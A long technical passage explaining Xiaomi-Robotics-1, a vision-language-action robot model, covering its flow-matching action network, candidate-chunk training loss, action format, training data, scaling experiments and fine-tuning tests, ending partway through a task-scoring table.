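The DiT also needs the timestep, since the same value can require opposite velocities. In the umbrella-stand example, a value of −0.32 requires a velocity of 0.32 at $\tau=0.2$ but −2.4 at $\tau=0.8$. The first π0 model mixed the timestep into the noisy movements before they entered the network. Xiaomi instead uses adaptive normalisation, as π0.5 does. A small network converts $\tau$ into numbers that rescale and shift the calculations in the DiT's layers, so the DiT doesn't have to carry the timestep all the way through from its input.

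### A second predictor for training

While the DiT learns to remove noise, the VLM learns to predict movements by itself. Xiaomi adds a few tokens after the images and the instruction, and the VLM's outputs at these positions give $K$ complete candidate chunks and a score for each. The technique, called Choice Policies, comes from *Coordinated Humanoid Manipulation with Choice Policies* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which developed it as a fast way to control humanoid robots. Because there are several candidates, one can go left of the umbrella stand and another can go right.

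The training rule has to keep the candidates from all drifting to the average. It does this by correcting only the candidate closest to the recorded movement. Xiaomi measures closeness by adding up the absolute differences between the numbers in the two chunks, which is the $L_1$ distance. The score $\hat s_k$ is the VLM's estimate of that distance for candidate $k$, so a low score is good. If $s_k$ is the true distance and $\hat a^*$ is the closest candidate, the loss is

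$$L_{\text{Regression}}=\lVert \hat a^{*}-a\rVert_1+\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\hat s_k-s_k)^2.$$

For an example with three candidates, let the recorded movement be 0.8 again and reduce each chunk to one number.

| Candidate | Movement | True distance | Predicted score | Squared score error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.04 |
| C | −0.7 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 |

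Candidate B is the closest, so its distance of 0.1 counts towards the loss. The score errors add 0.30, so the total loss is 0.40. Training then moves B towards 0.8 and adjusts all three scores, but it doesn't directly correct the movements of A and C. This is useful because C is a good way to go round the stand on the left. When a recording has a movement of −0.8, C will be the closest and training will correct it instead.

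The scores matter a great deal when a robot acts directly on the candidates. Qi and colleagues trained a humanoid on 100 demonstrations of picking up a plate, passing it to the other hand and putting it in a dishwasher rack. Using five candidates and the learned scores, the robot got the plate into the rack in 7 of 10 attempts. It succeeded in 3 attempts when the software picked a candidate at random and in none when the software averaged all five. An ordinary network that gives a single answer and a network that removes noise step by step each succeeded in 5 attempts. The lead over those two networks could easily be luck, but the failure of averaging fits the theory well.

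In that test, Qi and colleagues found that the robot used one candidate mainly for reaching and passing the plate and another for grasping it, so the candidates didn't correspond neatly to different routes. Something similar may happen in Xiaomi's VLM, though the company hasn't published what its candidates look like or how many there are.

#### How it helps the DiT

Xiaomi-Robotics-1's movements come from the DiT, not from the candidates, which are there to change the VLM during training. A VLM may need to recognise a shoe to answer a question about a picture, but it rarely needs the angle of the heel to within a few degrees. Predicting a grasp requires that kind of detail. The extra loss pushes the VLM to represent such details, and the DiT can then read them from the cache.

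The VLM could in principle learn the same thing from the DiT's errors, because training can trace them back through the attention calculation. At first, though, the untrained DiT makes poor use of the cache, so the corrections it sends back are not very informative. The candidates train the VLM directly from the first example. Xiaomi states that this speeds up training, which is plausible, but gives no figure for the time saved.

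*Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) warns that corrections from a new action network can disturb the VLM's training, especially when the action network starts with random weights. It blocks those corrections and teaches the VLM about movements separately, using movements represented as discrete symbols. *FineART* uses a similar block. In Xiaomi's previous model, the VLM first learned to predict candidates, and then the team froze it while training the DiT.

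Xiaomi trains the new model's two networks together and adds their losses. It doesn't mention stopping the DiT's errors from changing the VLM, so they presumably do. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 therefore differs from its predecessor in its data, the depth of its DiT, and how its two networks learn.

### Why the DiT can't see the candidates

An attention mask hides the added tokens from the DiT, so it can read only the VLM's cached keys and values for the images and the instruction. Xiaomi also tried letting the DiT read the keys and values for the VLM's candidates, which are attempts at the same chunk the DiT has to produce, but the model performed worse.

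*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* hypothesizes that the DiT copied the VLM's candidates because this was easier than working out movements from the images and words. Copying would reduce the training loss quickly, because training pulls the best candidate towards the right answer. But the DiT would then learn less about objects such as shoes and cabinets, and it would repeat the VLM's mistakes.

Xiaomi doesn't report how much performance fell, on which tasks, or whether it measured the fall on a robot or on recorded data. The team observed the decline directly, so there is little reason to doubt it, but the explanation is less certain. For instance, the candidates may be more accurate for rooms in the training data than for new ones. A DiT that learned to rely on them could then do badly in a new room even if it combined them sensibly with the images. One could test for copying by changing the candidates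 while keeping the images the same, and checking whether the DiT's movements change to match.

In Xiaomi's previous model, the engineers supplied the last few movements from one chunk so that the next would join smoothly, but they concluded that the DiT could copy those movements and rely less on the camera images. They used a mask there too, to hide the earlier movements from the later part of the new chunk. *VLAFlow* (2026) describes a similar precaution in a model that predicts both movements and features of the future scene. Its mask stops the scene prediction from using the movements, to prevent what the developers call "shortcut prediction". These cases make copying a reasonable first guess, but they involve different tokens and don't settle what happened in Xiaomi-Robotics-1.

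The mask lets a robot run without the second predictor and still produce the same movements. Qwen3-VL processes its tokens in order, and earlier tokens can't use information from later ones. The tokens for the candidates come last, so removing them doesn't change the results for the images and the instruction. The VLM also keeps what it learned from making the candidates.

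## The two training stages, from handheld grippers to robots

Xiaomi trains the model first on the handheld-gripper recordings and then on a smaller collection that comes mostly from robots. On its *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* project page, the company compares this to training language models, which learn from a huge amount of text before a shorter stage teaches them to respond to requests. The comparison works fairly well for the wording of instructions, but language model training has no equivalent to the change from handheld grippers to robots.

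### Pre-training on movements and pictures

In pre-training, Xiaomi minimises the sum of three errors:

$$L=L_{\text{Flow}}+L_{\text{Regression}}+0.1\,L_{\text{Text}}$$

The flow loss trains the DiT to turn noise into movements, and the regression loss trains the VLM to produce candidate chunks. The text loss is computed on pictures paired with text, such as a photograph with a question and its answer. The VLM predicts each word from the picture and the words before it, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the correct word. If that probability is 25%, the loss is −ln 0.25 = 1.39, which the weight of 0.1 reduces to 0.139. Text and movement errors are in different units, so this weight doesn't necessarily give text a tenth of the influence of movement.

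Xiaomi mixes movement data and image-text data at a ratio of nine to one. The image-text data comes from a collection of more than 80 million samples that Xiaomi built for its previous model. The collection includes captions, questions about pictures, and exercises in locating a named object and planning a task. Some of these exercises are made from robot recordings.

Without such data, a VLM that trains only on movements loses its ability to answer questions. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* compares two versions of the earlier model on ten image-understanding tests. The version trained without image-text data scored zero on all ten. The version trained on one part image-text data to six parts movement data stayed close to the original Qwen3-VL on most of them. On POPE, which checks whether a model reports objects that aren't in the picture, it scored 88.5, compared with 89.7 for the original. Its score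 on questions about charts dropped more, from 76.8 to 59.2.

The zero scores probably overstate the loss. POPE consists of yes-or-no questions, so even random answers would score well above zero, and the network had most likely stopped producing usable answers. It may still have recognised much in the pictures. Xiaomi didn't test that version on a robot, so the comparison doesn't show how much image-text data helps a robot find objects.

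There is still good reason to expect some benefit, because the movement data covers only objects that somebody picked up in front of a camera, while image-text data covers far more. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026), which describes a robot model from Alibaba's Qwen team, lists unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and instructions as the cases where knowledge from image-text data helps. Xiaomi's model may also benefit because all the text paired with its pre-training movements is machine-written description in a single style, and the image-text data keeps the VLM training on other kinds of language.

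#### Getting more from each pass

Xiaomi speeds up training in two ways. The first is packing, which handles examples of unequal length. Graphics cards work most easily on blocks of equal size, so a simple program pads short examples with blank tokens. Padding three examples of 300, 500 and 1,000 tokens to 1,000 each takes up 3,000 places, 40% of them blank. Packing places the examples end to end in a block of 2,000, which leaves only 10% blank. The program then needs a mask to stop the tokens of one example from attending to those of another.

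The other method is to use each pass through the VLM for four DiT exercises, each with fresh noise and a new timestep.

This adds little computation. The arithmetic grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens. A rough estimate for the 5B version assumes that the images and text come to 500 tokens and that a chunk has 30 movements, as it did in the robot tests of the previous model. One pass through the 604-million-parameter DiT then takes about 1% as much arithmetic as a pass through the 4.4-billion-parameter VLM, so three extra exercises add about 3%. They are less useful than three extra recordings, since the shoe and the hallway stay the same, but averaging over four draws makes the training signal depend less on any single draw.

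### What goes into post-training

For Xiaomi-Robotics-0, post-training meant further training on data from one particular robot. For Xiaomi-Robotics-1, it has a broader purpose, which the project page divides into two parts. Embodiment alignment adapts what the network learned from handheld grippers to robot bodies. Instruction alignment replaces the long state-transition descriptions with requests a person might make.

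Post-training uses roughly 10,000 hours of movement data. Xiaomi recorded over 7,200 of those hours on its own robots in real homes, with tasks such as tidying a sofa, sorting a shoe cabinet and putting away kitchenware. A graphic that The Decoder reproduces shows two kinds of robot, a mobile manipulator and a dual-arm robot. At least 1,000 more hours come from UMI devices. People marked the start and end of each action in these recordings and wrote the instructions.

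The remainder comes from three public datasets that Xiaomi filtered: Bridge V2, RT-1 and DROID. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* puts DROID at about 500 hours, while *APT* (2026), which presents another robot model, uses a version with fewer trajectories and about 350 hours.

| Source | Approximate hours | Body |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi's own robots | over 7,200 | Wheeled robot and two-armed robot |
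| Hand-annotated UMI data | over 1,000 | Handheld grippers |
| DROID | 350 to 500 | Franka arm |
| Bridge V2 and RT-1 | under 600 together | WidowX arm and Google's robot |

These figures add up to around 9,000 hours. Xiaomi gives its own two amounts only as minimums, which could account for the difference.

Xiaomi draws training examples from four sources in the ratio 0.5:0.5:0.5:8.5, rather than in proportion to their hours. Its own robot recordings supply 85% of the examples. The other three sources, presumably the UMI recordings, the public robot datasets and image-text data, supply 5% each. If so, training uses each hour from Xiaomi's robots more than twice as often as each hour of hand-annotated UMI data.

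The handheld recordings therefore dominate the first stage, and Xiaomi's own robots dominate the second, with a share of the training even larger than their share of the hours. This makes sense if the aim is to make those robots work well, but it also means that the finished model has been trained far less on anyone else's robots.

Xiaomi may also have limited the public datasets because data from different robots can interfere. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* by pre-training a model on several data mixtures and then fine-tuning it on 24 simulated kitchen tasks. Without pre-training, the model succeeded 45.1% of the time. Pre-training on a public collection that included DROID, Bridge and RT-1 raised this to 54.7%, but adding real data from more types of robot lowered it to 48.8%, despite a shared action format. The extra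 data may have been harmful, or it may only have left less training time for the more useful recordings.

### One action format for different bodies

Xiaomi uses UMI's relative format for every gripper, whether a person or a robot arm holds it:

$$a_{t+i}=T_t^{-1}T_{t+i}.$$

On a flat surface, a pose needs only two coordinates and a heading $\theta$, the direction in which the gripper points. If $p_t$ is the position, the formula gives the movement

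$$\begin{pmatrix}\text{forward}\\ \text{left}\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\cos\theta&\sin\theta\\-\sin\theta&\cos\theta\end{pmatrix}(p_{t+i}-p_t).$$

Suppose a person pushes a handheld gripper 10 cm forward, and two robot arms do the same with theirs. The arms stand in different places and face different directions, and each measures positions from its own base. Numbers below are in centimetres.

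| Device | Start | Heading | End | Change in its own coordinates | Relative movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handheld gripper | (120, 50) | 0° | (130, 50) | (10, 0) | (10, 0) |
| Arm A | (40, 10) | 90° | (40, 20) | (0, 10) | (10, 0) |
| Arm B | (30, −20) | 180° | (20, −20) | (−10, 0) | (10, 0) |

For arm A, the cosine of 90° is 0 and the sine is 1, so the forward movement is 0 × 0 + 1 × 10 = 10 and the leftward movement is −1 × 0 + 0 × 10 = 0. None of the grippers turned, so the rotation part of the action is zero in all three cases. The network can learn "10 cm forward" from the person and use the same numbers for either arm.

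This works only if "forward" is the same axis on every gripper. If one dataset's axes were rotated a quarter turn, the same push would appear as 10 cm sideways. Subtracting the starting pose corrects for differences in the room's coordinates but not in the gripper's own axes, so Xiaomi aligned the axes of all its devices. The problem is common in public data. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* found that datasets defined the frames differently even for the same model of robot, and that some placed the frame's origin at a different point on the gripper. When a gripper turns around its fingertips, an origin at the fingertips stays still, but one 15 cm further back moves through an arc.

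#### Driving, bending and missing values

For wheeled robots, the format also includes a base velocity and a relative waist movement. Xiaomi uses a mask to leave these values out of the loss when a recording lacks them. For a chunk with values numbered $j$, the masked flow loss is

$$L_{\text{Flow}}=\sum_j m_j\,(v_j-u_j)^2,$$

where $v_j$ is the predicted velocity in the flow calculation, $u_j$ is the correct one, and $m_j$ is 1 if the recording contains that value and 0 if it doesn't.

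Filling the gaps with zeros would be simpler, but a zero would also be a command not to move. The network would learn from 100,000 hours of handheld data that the base should stand still, even in recordings where the person walked across the room. The same mask lets a single-arm dataset such as DROID train one arm without teaching the other to stay still.

Walking causes another problem that a mask can't solve. A robot's controller commonly measures the gripper's position relative to the robot's body, as in the format that *Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA* (2026) describes for another recent robot model. If the robot drives 10 cm forward with its arm still, that format records zero gripper movement and a positive base velocity. If a person walks 10 cm forward with a handheld gripper, the recorded gripper movement is 10 cm. If Xiaomi measures its wheeled robots in this way, the two recordings represent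 nearly the same motion with different numbers, and the network has to learn from the robot data when to drive and when to reach.

#### How much the format matters

Xiaomi doesn't compare its action format with others, but Wang and colleagues tested the same formula against three alternatives. Two of these described each step relative to the previous step instead of the start of the chunk. With both, a real Franka arm jittered in place and completed no tasks. Step-by-step movements lowered performance much less in Chi and colleagues' cup test, so the total failure may be partly due to the controller or model that Wang and colleagues used.

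The remaining alternative measured movement from the start of the chunk but along the fixed axes of the room. In the planar example, this would give the three different answers in the column for each device's own coordinates. Wang and colleagues still found no significant difference between the two formats on the Franka arm, which isn't surprising because the fixed axes never change for a single arm bolted in one place. In the simulated kitchens, which vary more, using the gripper's own axes worked better. Pre-training raised the success rate from 45.1% to 50.0% with those axes, and from 38.3% to 40.8% with the room's.

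The evidence is therefore strong for measuring from the start of the chunk and weaker for using the gripper's axes. Using the gripper's axes probably helps Xiaomi more than it would help a laboratory with one arm, because Xiaomi's recordings come from many places that share no coordinate system.

*Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* and *APT* instead express movements in camera coordinates, so that motions that look alike in the picture have similar numbers. For a camera mounted on the gripper, this is close to Xiaomi's format because the camera and gripper move together. The two formats would differ more for a camera on a person's head.

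### What still differs between a person and a robot

Even when the relative actions are identical, a robot arm may hit a joint limit or an obstacle that a person's arm would avoid. The relative format doesn't capture this because it omits where the arm is attached.

Before training, some teams remove recordings that a robot couldn't follow. *VISTA* (2026) checks whether a robot could reach each pose, avoid collisions and follow the path closely enough. *Spatial-UMI-Dream* (2026) replays recordings in a simulator and discards an entire episode if it exceeds the robot's limits. Xiaomi's robot data can teach the network some of these limits indirectly, since it contains only movements that a robot managed to make. But in situations unlike any in that data, the network may use a movement it learned from a person.

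The numbers in an action chunk also depend on speed. If a person moves a gripper at 30 cm per second and the recording has 30 steps per second, each step adds 1 cm. A teleoperated robot moving at half that speed adds 0.5 cm per step, even if it follows the same path to the same shoe. The network has to infer from the images and the robot's state which speed fits. The Qwen team slowed its recordings of human hands by factors of about 1.7 to 4, depending on the dataset, to match its robot data. The speed gap with robots should be smaller for handheld grippers, which are slower to use than bare hands.

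Another difference is that the robot's gripper responds to commands with a delay. In one example, *Spatial-UMI-Dream* measured an average error of 12.49 mm between the requested and actual finger openings. After the developers modelled the delay and corrected the commands for it, the error fell to 2.85 mm. When a robot releases a shoe on a shelf, for example, such timing errors could matter as much as an error in the arm's position.

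The camera images still differ too, in viewpoint and because some show human arms. *Any2Act* (2026) converts the poses in UMI recordings to suit a particular robot but leaves the images unchanged. It calls the visible gripper and human arm a "residual gap" that the network has to handle. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of training data for robots, concludes that UMI data works best as a complement to robot data, not a complete replacement. Xiaomi's choice to spend most of post-training on its own robots fits that conclusion.

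### From descriptions to instructions

In post-training, the network has to learn to choose which hand and shelf to use, because an ordinary instruction may not name them. The text also covers a different span of time, because annotators divided the UMI data for post-training into whole actions instead of segments of equal length. Each instruction therefore describes a job with a beginning and an end, which matters because a robot putting away six shoes needs some sense of when it has finished with one.

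Some of the hand-written instructions are longer than everyday requests. One is to move a brown bottle from a table to a refrigerator shelf "with the left hand", and another specifies the nearest transparent box on the fourth layer of a shelf. These commands leave fewer choices to the network than "tidy the sofa" does. They are probably a useful intermediate step, because the network learns to follow commands while the gripper and much of the detail stay the same as before.

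The training data combines bodies and wording as follows.

| | State-transition descriptions | Ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Handheld grippers | over 100,000 hours | over 1,000 hours |
| Robots | none | over 7,200 hours, plus public datasets |

Xiaomi doesn't test the two alignments separately. It varies the amount of pre-training data and the model size, then applies the same post-training recipe to each version. The resulting success rates reflect both the new body and the new wording, which most post-training examples introduce together.

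Xiaomi could separate the effect of the change of body from that of the change in wording by filling the empty cell in the table. It would run its labelling software on the robot recordings, post-train a model on robots with the resulting state-transition descriptions, and give the robot similar descriptions during a test. If that model did well, the change of body would be the easier part, and any further loss with ordinary instructions would come from the wording. Removing the hand-annotated UMI data from the normal recipe would take less work, and would show whether those 1,000 hours of human labelling help a robot follow instructions or whether the instructions in the robot data are enough.

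## What more data and larger models gained

Xiaomi ran its scaling experiments on about 20,000 hours of handheld recordings, a fifth of what it had collected, because it lacked the computing resources to use more. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* describes training the 5B model on about 2,500, 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours, and the 2B and 10B models on the full 20,000. The team measured how closely each model predicted people's movements in recordings it had not trained on. It then post-trained the models and counted how often a robot using them finished four household jobs.

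### Predicting people's movements

The prediction test uses the mean squared error (MSE). If a chunk contains $n$ numbers, $a_j$ is a recorded one and $\hat a_j$ is the DiT's version of it, then

$$\text{MSE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(\hat a_j-a_j)^2.$$

The error was lower with more data. With 2,500 and 5,000 hours, it fell at first and then rose, which is the usual sign of overfitting. When a network overfits, it keeps improving on its training examples by memorising details, such as the layout of one kitchen, that don't help with other recordings. Xiaomi stopped those two runs early. With 10,000 and 20,000 hours, the error fell throughout training, and faster with 20,000.

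Over the same number of training examples, the network with 2,500 hours of data also trains on each hour eight times as often as the one with 20,000. Extra recordings therefore make longer training worthwhile, and the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of the recordings from that of the longer training. Someone deciding whether to collect more data would want both anyway. A bigger concern is that Xiaomi doesn't specify which stage of the 2,500-hour run it used in the robot tests. If the error had already started to rise by then, the smallest dataset looks worse than it should.

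Larger networks had lower errors too, but error varied less across the three model sizes than across the four amounts of data. Xiaomi suggests that a few billion parameters may be enough to capture 20,000 hours of recordings, which would make data the main bottleneck.

The MSE is an imperfect guide to how well a robot will perform. In the umbrella-stand example, half the people moved the gripper to −0.8 and half to 0.8. A model that picks a side at random matches the recording half the time and is off by 1.6 the other half, so its average squared error is 1.28. A model that always predicts 0 has an error of only 0.64, but it steers the gripper into the stand. For its GEN-0 model, Generalist also uses a second measure that better detects whether a model commits to one option. Xiaomi later tested its networks on robots, which is more convincing than either measure.

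### Four jobs in unfamiliar rooms

The test tasks were shoe storage, bag packing, table organisation and sofa tidying. All four appear in the post-training data, but the rooms and objects used in the test do not. Xiaomi used the same post-training recipe for every network. To reduce overfitting, it trained on a varied subset of its own robot recordings instead of all 7,200 hours.

| Model | Handheld pre-training | Success across the four jobs |
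|---|---|---|
| 5B | None | 26% |
| 5B | 2,500 hours | 53% |
| 5B | 10,000 hours | about 69% |
| 5B | 20,000 hours | 75% |
| 2B | 20,000 hours | 61% |
| 10B | 20,000 hours | 79% |

The figure for 10,000 hours follows from Xiaomi's statement that the last doubling of data added 6 percentage points. Success rose with each increase in data, so the success rate of the network trained on 5,000 hours must be between 53% and 69%.

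The network that scored 26% in the table went straight from Qwen3-VL to post-training. It learned from the same robot recordings as the others and differed only in having no handheld data, so the increase in robot data since Xiaomi-Robotics-0 can't explain why the network with 20,000 hours of handheld data scored 49 points higher.

The comparison still puts the 26% network at somewhat of a disadvantage, because its DiT started post-training with random weights, while the DiTs in the other networks had already been trained on thousands of hours of movements. Longer training on the robot data might have made up part of the difference or caused more overfitting, but Xiaomi reports no such run.

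The first 2,500 hours added 27 points and the next 17,500 added 22. A company with a small budget could therefore get much of the benefit from an eighth of the recordings, at least on similar tasks.

#### Where the gains came from

The success rate rose most on the shoe task, from 0% for the network trained without handheld data to 75% for the one trained with 20,000 hours of it. Xiaomi says the gains are largest on tasks with a lot of contact between the gripper and the object, and fitting a shoe onto a shelf is a reasonable example. If all four tasks count equally in the overall figure, the average success rate for the other three rose from about 35% to 75%.

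The gains from larger models were less even. Success on shoes rose from 58% for the 2B version to 75% for the 5B and 92% for the 10B, but on sofas the 10B version did slightly worse than the 5B, at 77% compared with 80%. The 10B version's average across the four jobs is about 4 points higher than the 5B's, and its 17-point gain on shoes accounts for all of that lead. Its small gains and losses on the other three jobs roughly cancel out.

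Xiaomi doesn't state the number of attempts in its text, but the percentages give some idea of it. The shoe results would fit 7, 9 and 11 successes in 12 attempts, and the sofa results would fit 24 and 23 in 30. Those are the smallest numbers of attempts that fit the rounded percentages, so the true numbers could be higher. If 12 and 30 are right, the 10B version leads because of two more successes with shoes.

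Liu and colleagues were unusually careful in choosing how many attempts to run when they tested RDT2, the model they trained on handheld recordings alone. They had a robot try one picking task 1,000 times to see how quickly the measured success rate settled, then chose 256 attempts for each later experiment. Even 256 attempts per model wouldn't reliably distinguish Xiaomi's two larger versions. If two models both truly succeed 77% of the time, their measured rates over 256 attempts each will differ by four points or more in over a quarter of comparisons.

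### Does data matter more than size?

The Decoder concluded from these experiments that more data brought much bigger gains than larger models did. The prediction errors support that. The robot results don't, if one compares the gain per doubling:

$$\text{Data: }\frac{75-53}{\log_2(20{,}000/2{,}500)}=\frac{22}{3}\approx 7.3\text{ points}$$

$$\text{Size: }\frac{79-61}{\log_2(10.5/2.6)}=\frac{18}{2.01}\approx 8.9\text{ points}$$

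The Decoder instead cites the rise from about 25% to 75%, which starts from a network trained without handheld data. The step from zero to 2,500 hours can't be measured in doublings. The size experiment has no comparable step, because even the smallest network has 2.6 billion parameters. The 49-point gain from data therefore shouldn't be compared with the 18-point gain from size.

Going from 2B to 5B added 14 points, but going from 5B to 10B added only 4, less than the 6 points from the last doubling of data. Increasing model size produced the larger average gain, but adding data produced the larger gain in the last step. A few lucky attempts could reverse either result, so they don't establish that size matters more than data. The models also differ in more than size because each starts from a different Qwen3-VL network. The larger networks are probably better at processing images and language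 before Xiaomi trains them on any movements.

There may be no general answer to how much a larger network helps, because that depends on how much data it has. Generalist found that its models with 1 billion parameters stopped improving early in pre-training, while those with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. Xiaomi compared model sizes only with 20,000 hours of data, and amounts of data only with the 5B model, so its experiments can't show whether the 10B model's lead would grow with all 100,000 hours.

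Liu and colleagues fitted a formula that makes the dependence explicit. For a network with $N$ parameters that has trained on $D$ tokens, they estimated the training loss of RDT2 as

$$\hat L(N,D)=2.11+\frac{4375}{N^{0.44}}+\frac{179}{D^{0.225}}.$$

The first number is the loss that neither more data nor a larger network can remove. The other two terms are the loss due to limited size and limited data. For a network with 7 billion parameters, the size term is about 0.20, and doubling the network would remove about 0.05 of loss. Doubling the data would bring a larger gain, about 0.09, if the network had trained on 100 billion tokens, but about the same gain, 0.05, if it had trained on a trillion. These examples only illustrate the arithmetic, since Xiaomi's model has a different design and a different loss.

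One result from driving suggests increasing model size faster than data. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, lists a project with 500,000 hours of driving data in which the best model size grew 1.5 times as fast as the amount of data. Expense and speed also matter. To double its data, Xiaomi would have to pay people to record for another 20,000 hours or use recordings it already has. A network twice the size would need no new recordings, but the robot would take longer to compute each action chunk.

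#### More hours or more places

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) separately tested the effects of adding more demonstrations and adding more places and objects to the training data. A robot's performance in new places with new objects improved along a regular curve as the training data covered more places and objects. When the places and objects stayed fixed, adding demonstrations produced no clear curve. For the task of arranging a computer mouse, the curve implied that a near-perfect score would take 1,191 different combinations of place and object.

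Xiaomi doesn't explain how it chose the smaller portions of its 20,000 hours of recordings. If it chose at random, even an eighth of the recordings might cover most of the places, and the robot's improvement would come mainly from the extra hours. If it left out whole places, most of the improvement could come from the greater variety of places. The difference matters to a team planning its own recordings, because moving to a new home takes more effort than recording for longer in the same one.

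*Open-HumanWAM* (2026) finds, in controlled comparisons of how often robots succeed, that the diversity of first-person video improves results separately from the number of hours. *EgoStudy* (2026) finds that complete episodes and detailed captions also lower the prediction error on robot data. It also finds that world-action models, which predict future images along with movements, gain less from extra human video than VLAs do. Another team that doubled its hours could therefore see a larger or smaller gain than Xiaomi did.

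### What a scaling law has to predict

For language models, a scaling law is a formula that relates a model's error to the resources that went into it. *Physical AI* traces the idea to work from 2020, which found that the error follows a power law in model size, in the amount of data and in computing power. Some of those trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, a factor of over ten million. A simple power law for data has the form

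$$L(D)=\left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $D_c$ and $\alpha$ are constants that researchers estimate from their results. Every doubling of the data $D$ then multiplies the error by the same factor, $2^{-\alpha}$. If $\alpha$ is 0.3, that factor is 0.81, so each doubling removes 19% of the error that was left. The first doubling might need a thousand extra hours and a later one a hundred thousand, so the gains per hour shrink quickly. But because the factor stays the same, small runs can serve to forecast large ones.

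Xiaomi's experiments span an eightfold range of data and a fourfold range of model size. The company writes on its project page for *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* that success on real robots rises "steadily and predictably". 辛 goes further, crediting Xiaomi in a headline as the first in China to verify the scaling law for robots. In the article, 辛 defines the law loosely as predictable and steady improvement from more data and parameters, without levelling off early.

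It is fair to say that performance improved "steadily" with more data and larger models. "Predictably" is harder to accept, because Xiaomi fitted no formula and published no forecast that it could then check. The claim that Xiaomi was first in China is also doubtful, since Liu and colleagues at Tsinghua had published their formula in February. However, they fitted it only to prediction loss and did not measure how a robot's success changed with data and model size. The more original part of Xiaomi's work is that it measured this for models with no extra training for the room or the task.

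#### The formulas others fitted

Generalist fit a power law for GEN-0 that relates prediction error to the number of trajectories in pre-training. It pre-trained networks on different amounts of data, then trained them further on 16 sets of tasks and measured their error. It uses the power law to estimate, for example, how well a model would predict movements in a clothes-handling job after pre-training on a billion trajectories. More pre-training also raised the success rate in blind comparisons on real robots, but the power law describes only prediction error and doesn't forecast success rates.

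Two projects that pre-trained on first-person human video found a different shape. *HumanScale* (2026) fits the prediction error after robot training with

$$L=a-b\ln D,$$

in which every doubling removes the same amount of error instead of the same percentage. Between 100 and 5,000 hours, the formula accounts for 86% of the variation in error on tasks from the robot training data and 94% on other tasks. *EgoScale* (2026) reports an almost perfect fit, 99.8%, between 1,000 and 20,000 hours, and its robots completed more of their tasks as the hours increased. The formula can't hold indefinitely, because with enough data it would give an error below zero. Over a limited range, though, it can be hard to tell from a power law.

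*RoboJEPA* (2026), which studies models that predict how a scene will change, shows a good way to choose between scaling formulas. The team fitted several formulas to results from models with 22 million to 2 billion parameters, then checked which one best predicted the errors of models with 4 billion and 8 billion. This check is useful because a formula that fits existing results may not predict new ones. A more flexible version of the standard power law predicted the larger models' errors better than the standard version did.

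#### From 20,000 hours to 100,000

Xiaomi's robot failed 47% of the time with 2,500 hours of data, about 31% with 10,000 and 25% with 20,000. These results are consistent with a power law in which each doubling of the data removes 19% of failures. That rate of improvement isn't unusual. *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (2024) analysed 131 studies of data scaling and found an average exponent equivalent to a 17% reduction in error per doubling. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) also found a power law between failure rate and the number of demonstrations on three simulated tasks.

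Other curves fit nearly as well. Success might rise by 7.3 points with each doubling of the data, or it might level off at 80%, with the gap to 80% shrinking by 40% per doubling. The next table extends all three curves to 100,000 hours, which is 2.3 more doublings.

| | 2,500 hours | 10,000 hours | 20,000 hours | 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi's results | 53% | about 69% | 75% | |
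| 7.3 more points per doubling | 53% | 68% | 75% | 92% |
| 19% fewer failures per doubling | 53% | 69% | 75% | 85% |
| Levelling off at 80% | 53% | 70% | 74% | 78% |

The curves stay within four points of each other up to 20,000 hours and end 14 points apart. Because the number of attempts behind each result is uncertain, a gap of four points or less is too small to show which curve is right. Xiaomi sees no sign of saturation, but its results are compatible both with continued improvement and with a robot that hardly improves with more data.

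Work with larger datasets makes an early plateau less likely. GEN-0 used 270,000 hours, and *Open-HumanWAM* cites Dyna-2, which kept improving as its developers extended pre-training to a million hours of human video. Xiaomi has pre-trained a model on all 100,000 hours but hasn't published its success rate on the four household jobs. The other models were trained on different data and tested differently, so their results can't replace that figure.

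## Learning four new tasks from a few hours of demonstrations

In the out-of-the-box tests, the robot did jobs that were already in Xiaomi's robot recordings, though in other rooms. Users will eventually want it to do a job that isn't in those recordings. Someone then has to record demonstrations and fine-tune the model, and the amount of work depends on how many hours of demonstrations it needs. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* tests this kind of fine-tuning on four jobs that Xiaomi left out of its own robot data.

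### The jobs and the budgets

In phone packing, the robot puts a phone and its manual into a box and closes the lid, which requires its two arms to work together. In printer refilling, it picks up a stack of paper, passes it from one gripper to the other and pushes it into the tray. The paper bends wherever the gripper isn't holding it, so the far edge is hard to aim. Laundry loading requires a robot that can drive, because it has to open the washing machine, bring the basket to the door, put the clothes in, take the basket away and close the door. Box packing is physically simpler, but the robot has to work out from the instruction which five objects belong in the box.

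The model may already have been trained on these tasks. Xiaomi excluded them from its in-house robot recordings but doesn't say it excluded them from the handheld recordings, which cover homes, offices and more than 260 tasks, and may well include someone loading a washing machine with a handheld gripper. Such overlap is fine for building a useful robot, since the handheld data is meant to teach the model these skills. But the experiment may then measure how quickly a skill transfers from handheld grippers to a robot, which is easier than learning it from scratch.

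Xiaomi recorded 144 hours of demonstrations for the four jobs, an average of 36 hours each. It also made a smaller set from a quarter of each job's data, 36 hours in total and an average of 9 per job. Printer refilling had the most data, with 10.3 hours in the smaller set. One operator could record 36 hours in a working week if every minute were usable. Xiaomi fine-tuned its model on all four jobs together, so demonstrations of one job may also have helped the model with another.

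### Scoring an unfinished job

Xiaomi gave each model ten attempts at each job and measured both the success rate and the progress. Progress gives points for the steps completed. For printer refilling, they are:

| Step | Points |
|---|---|
| Grasp the paper | 20 |
| Hand it over to the other gripper | 20 |
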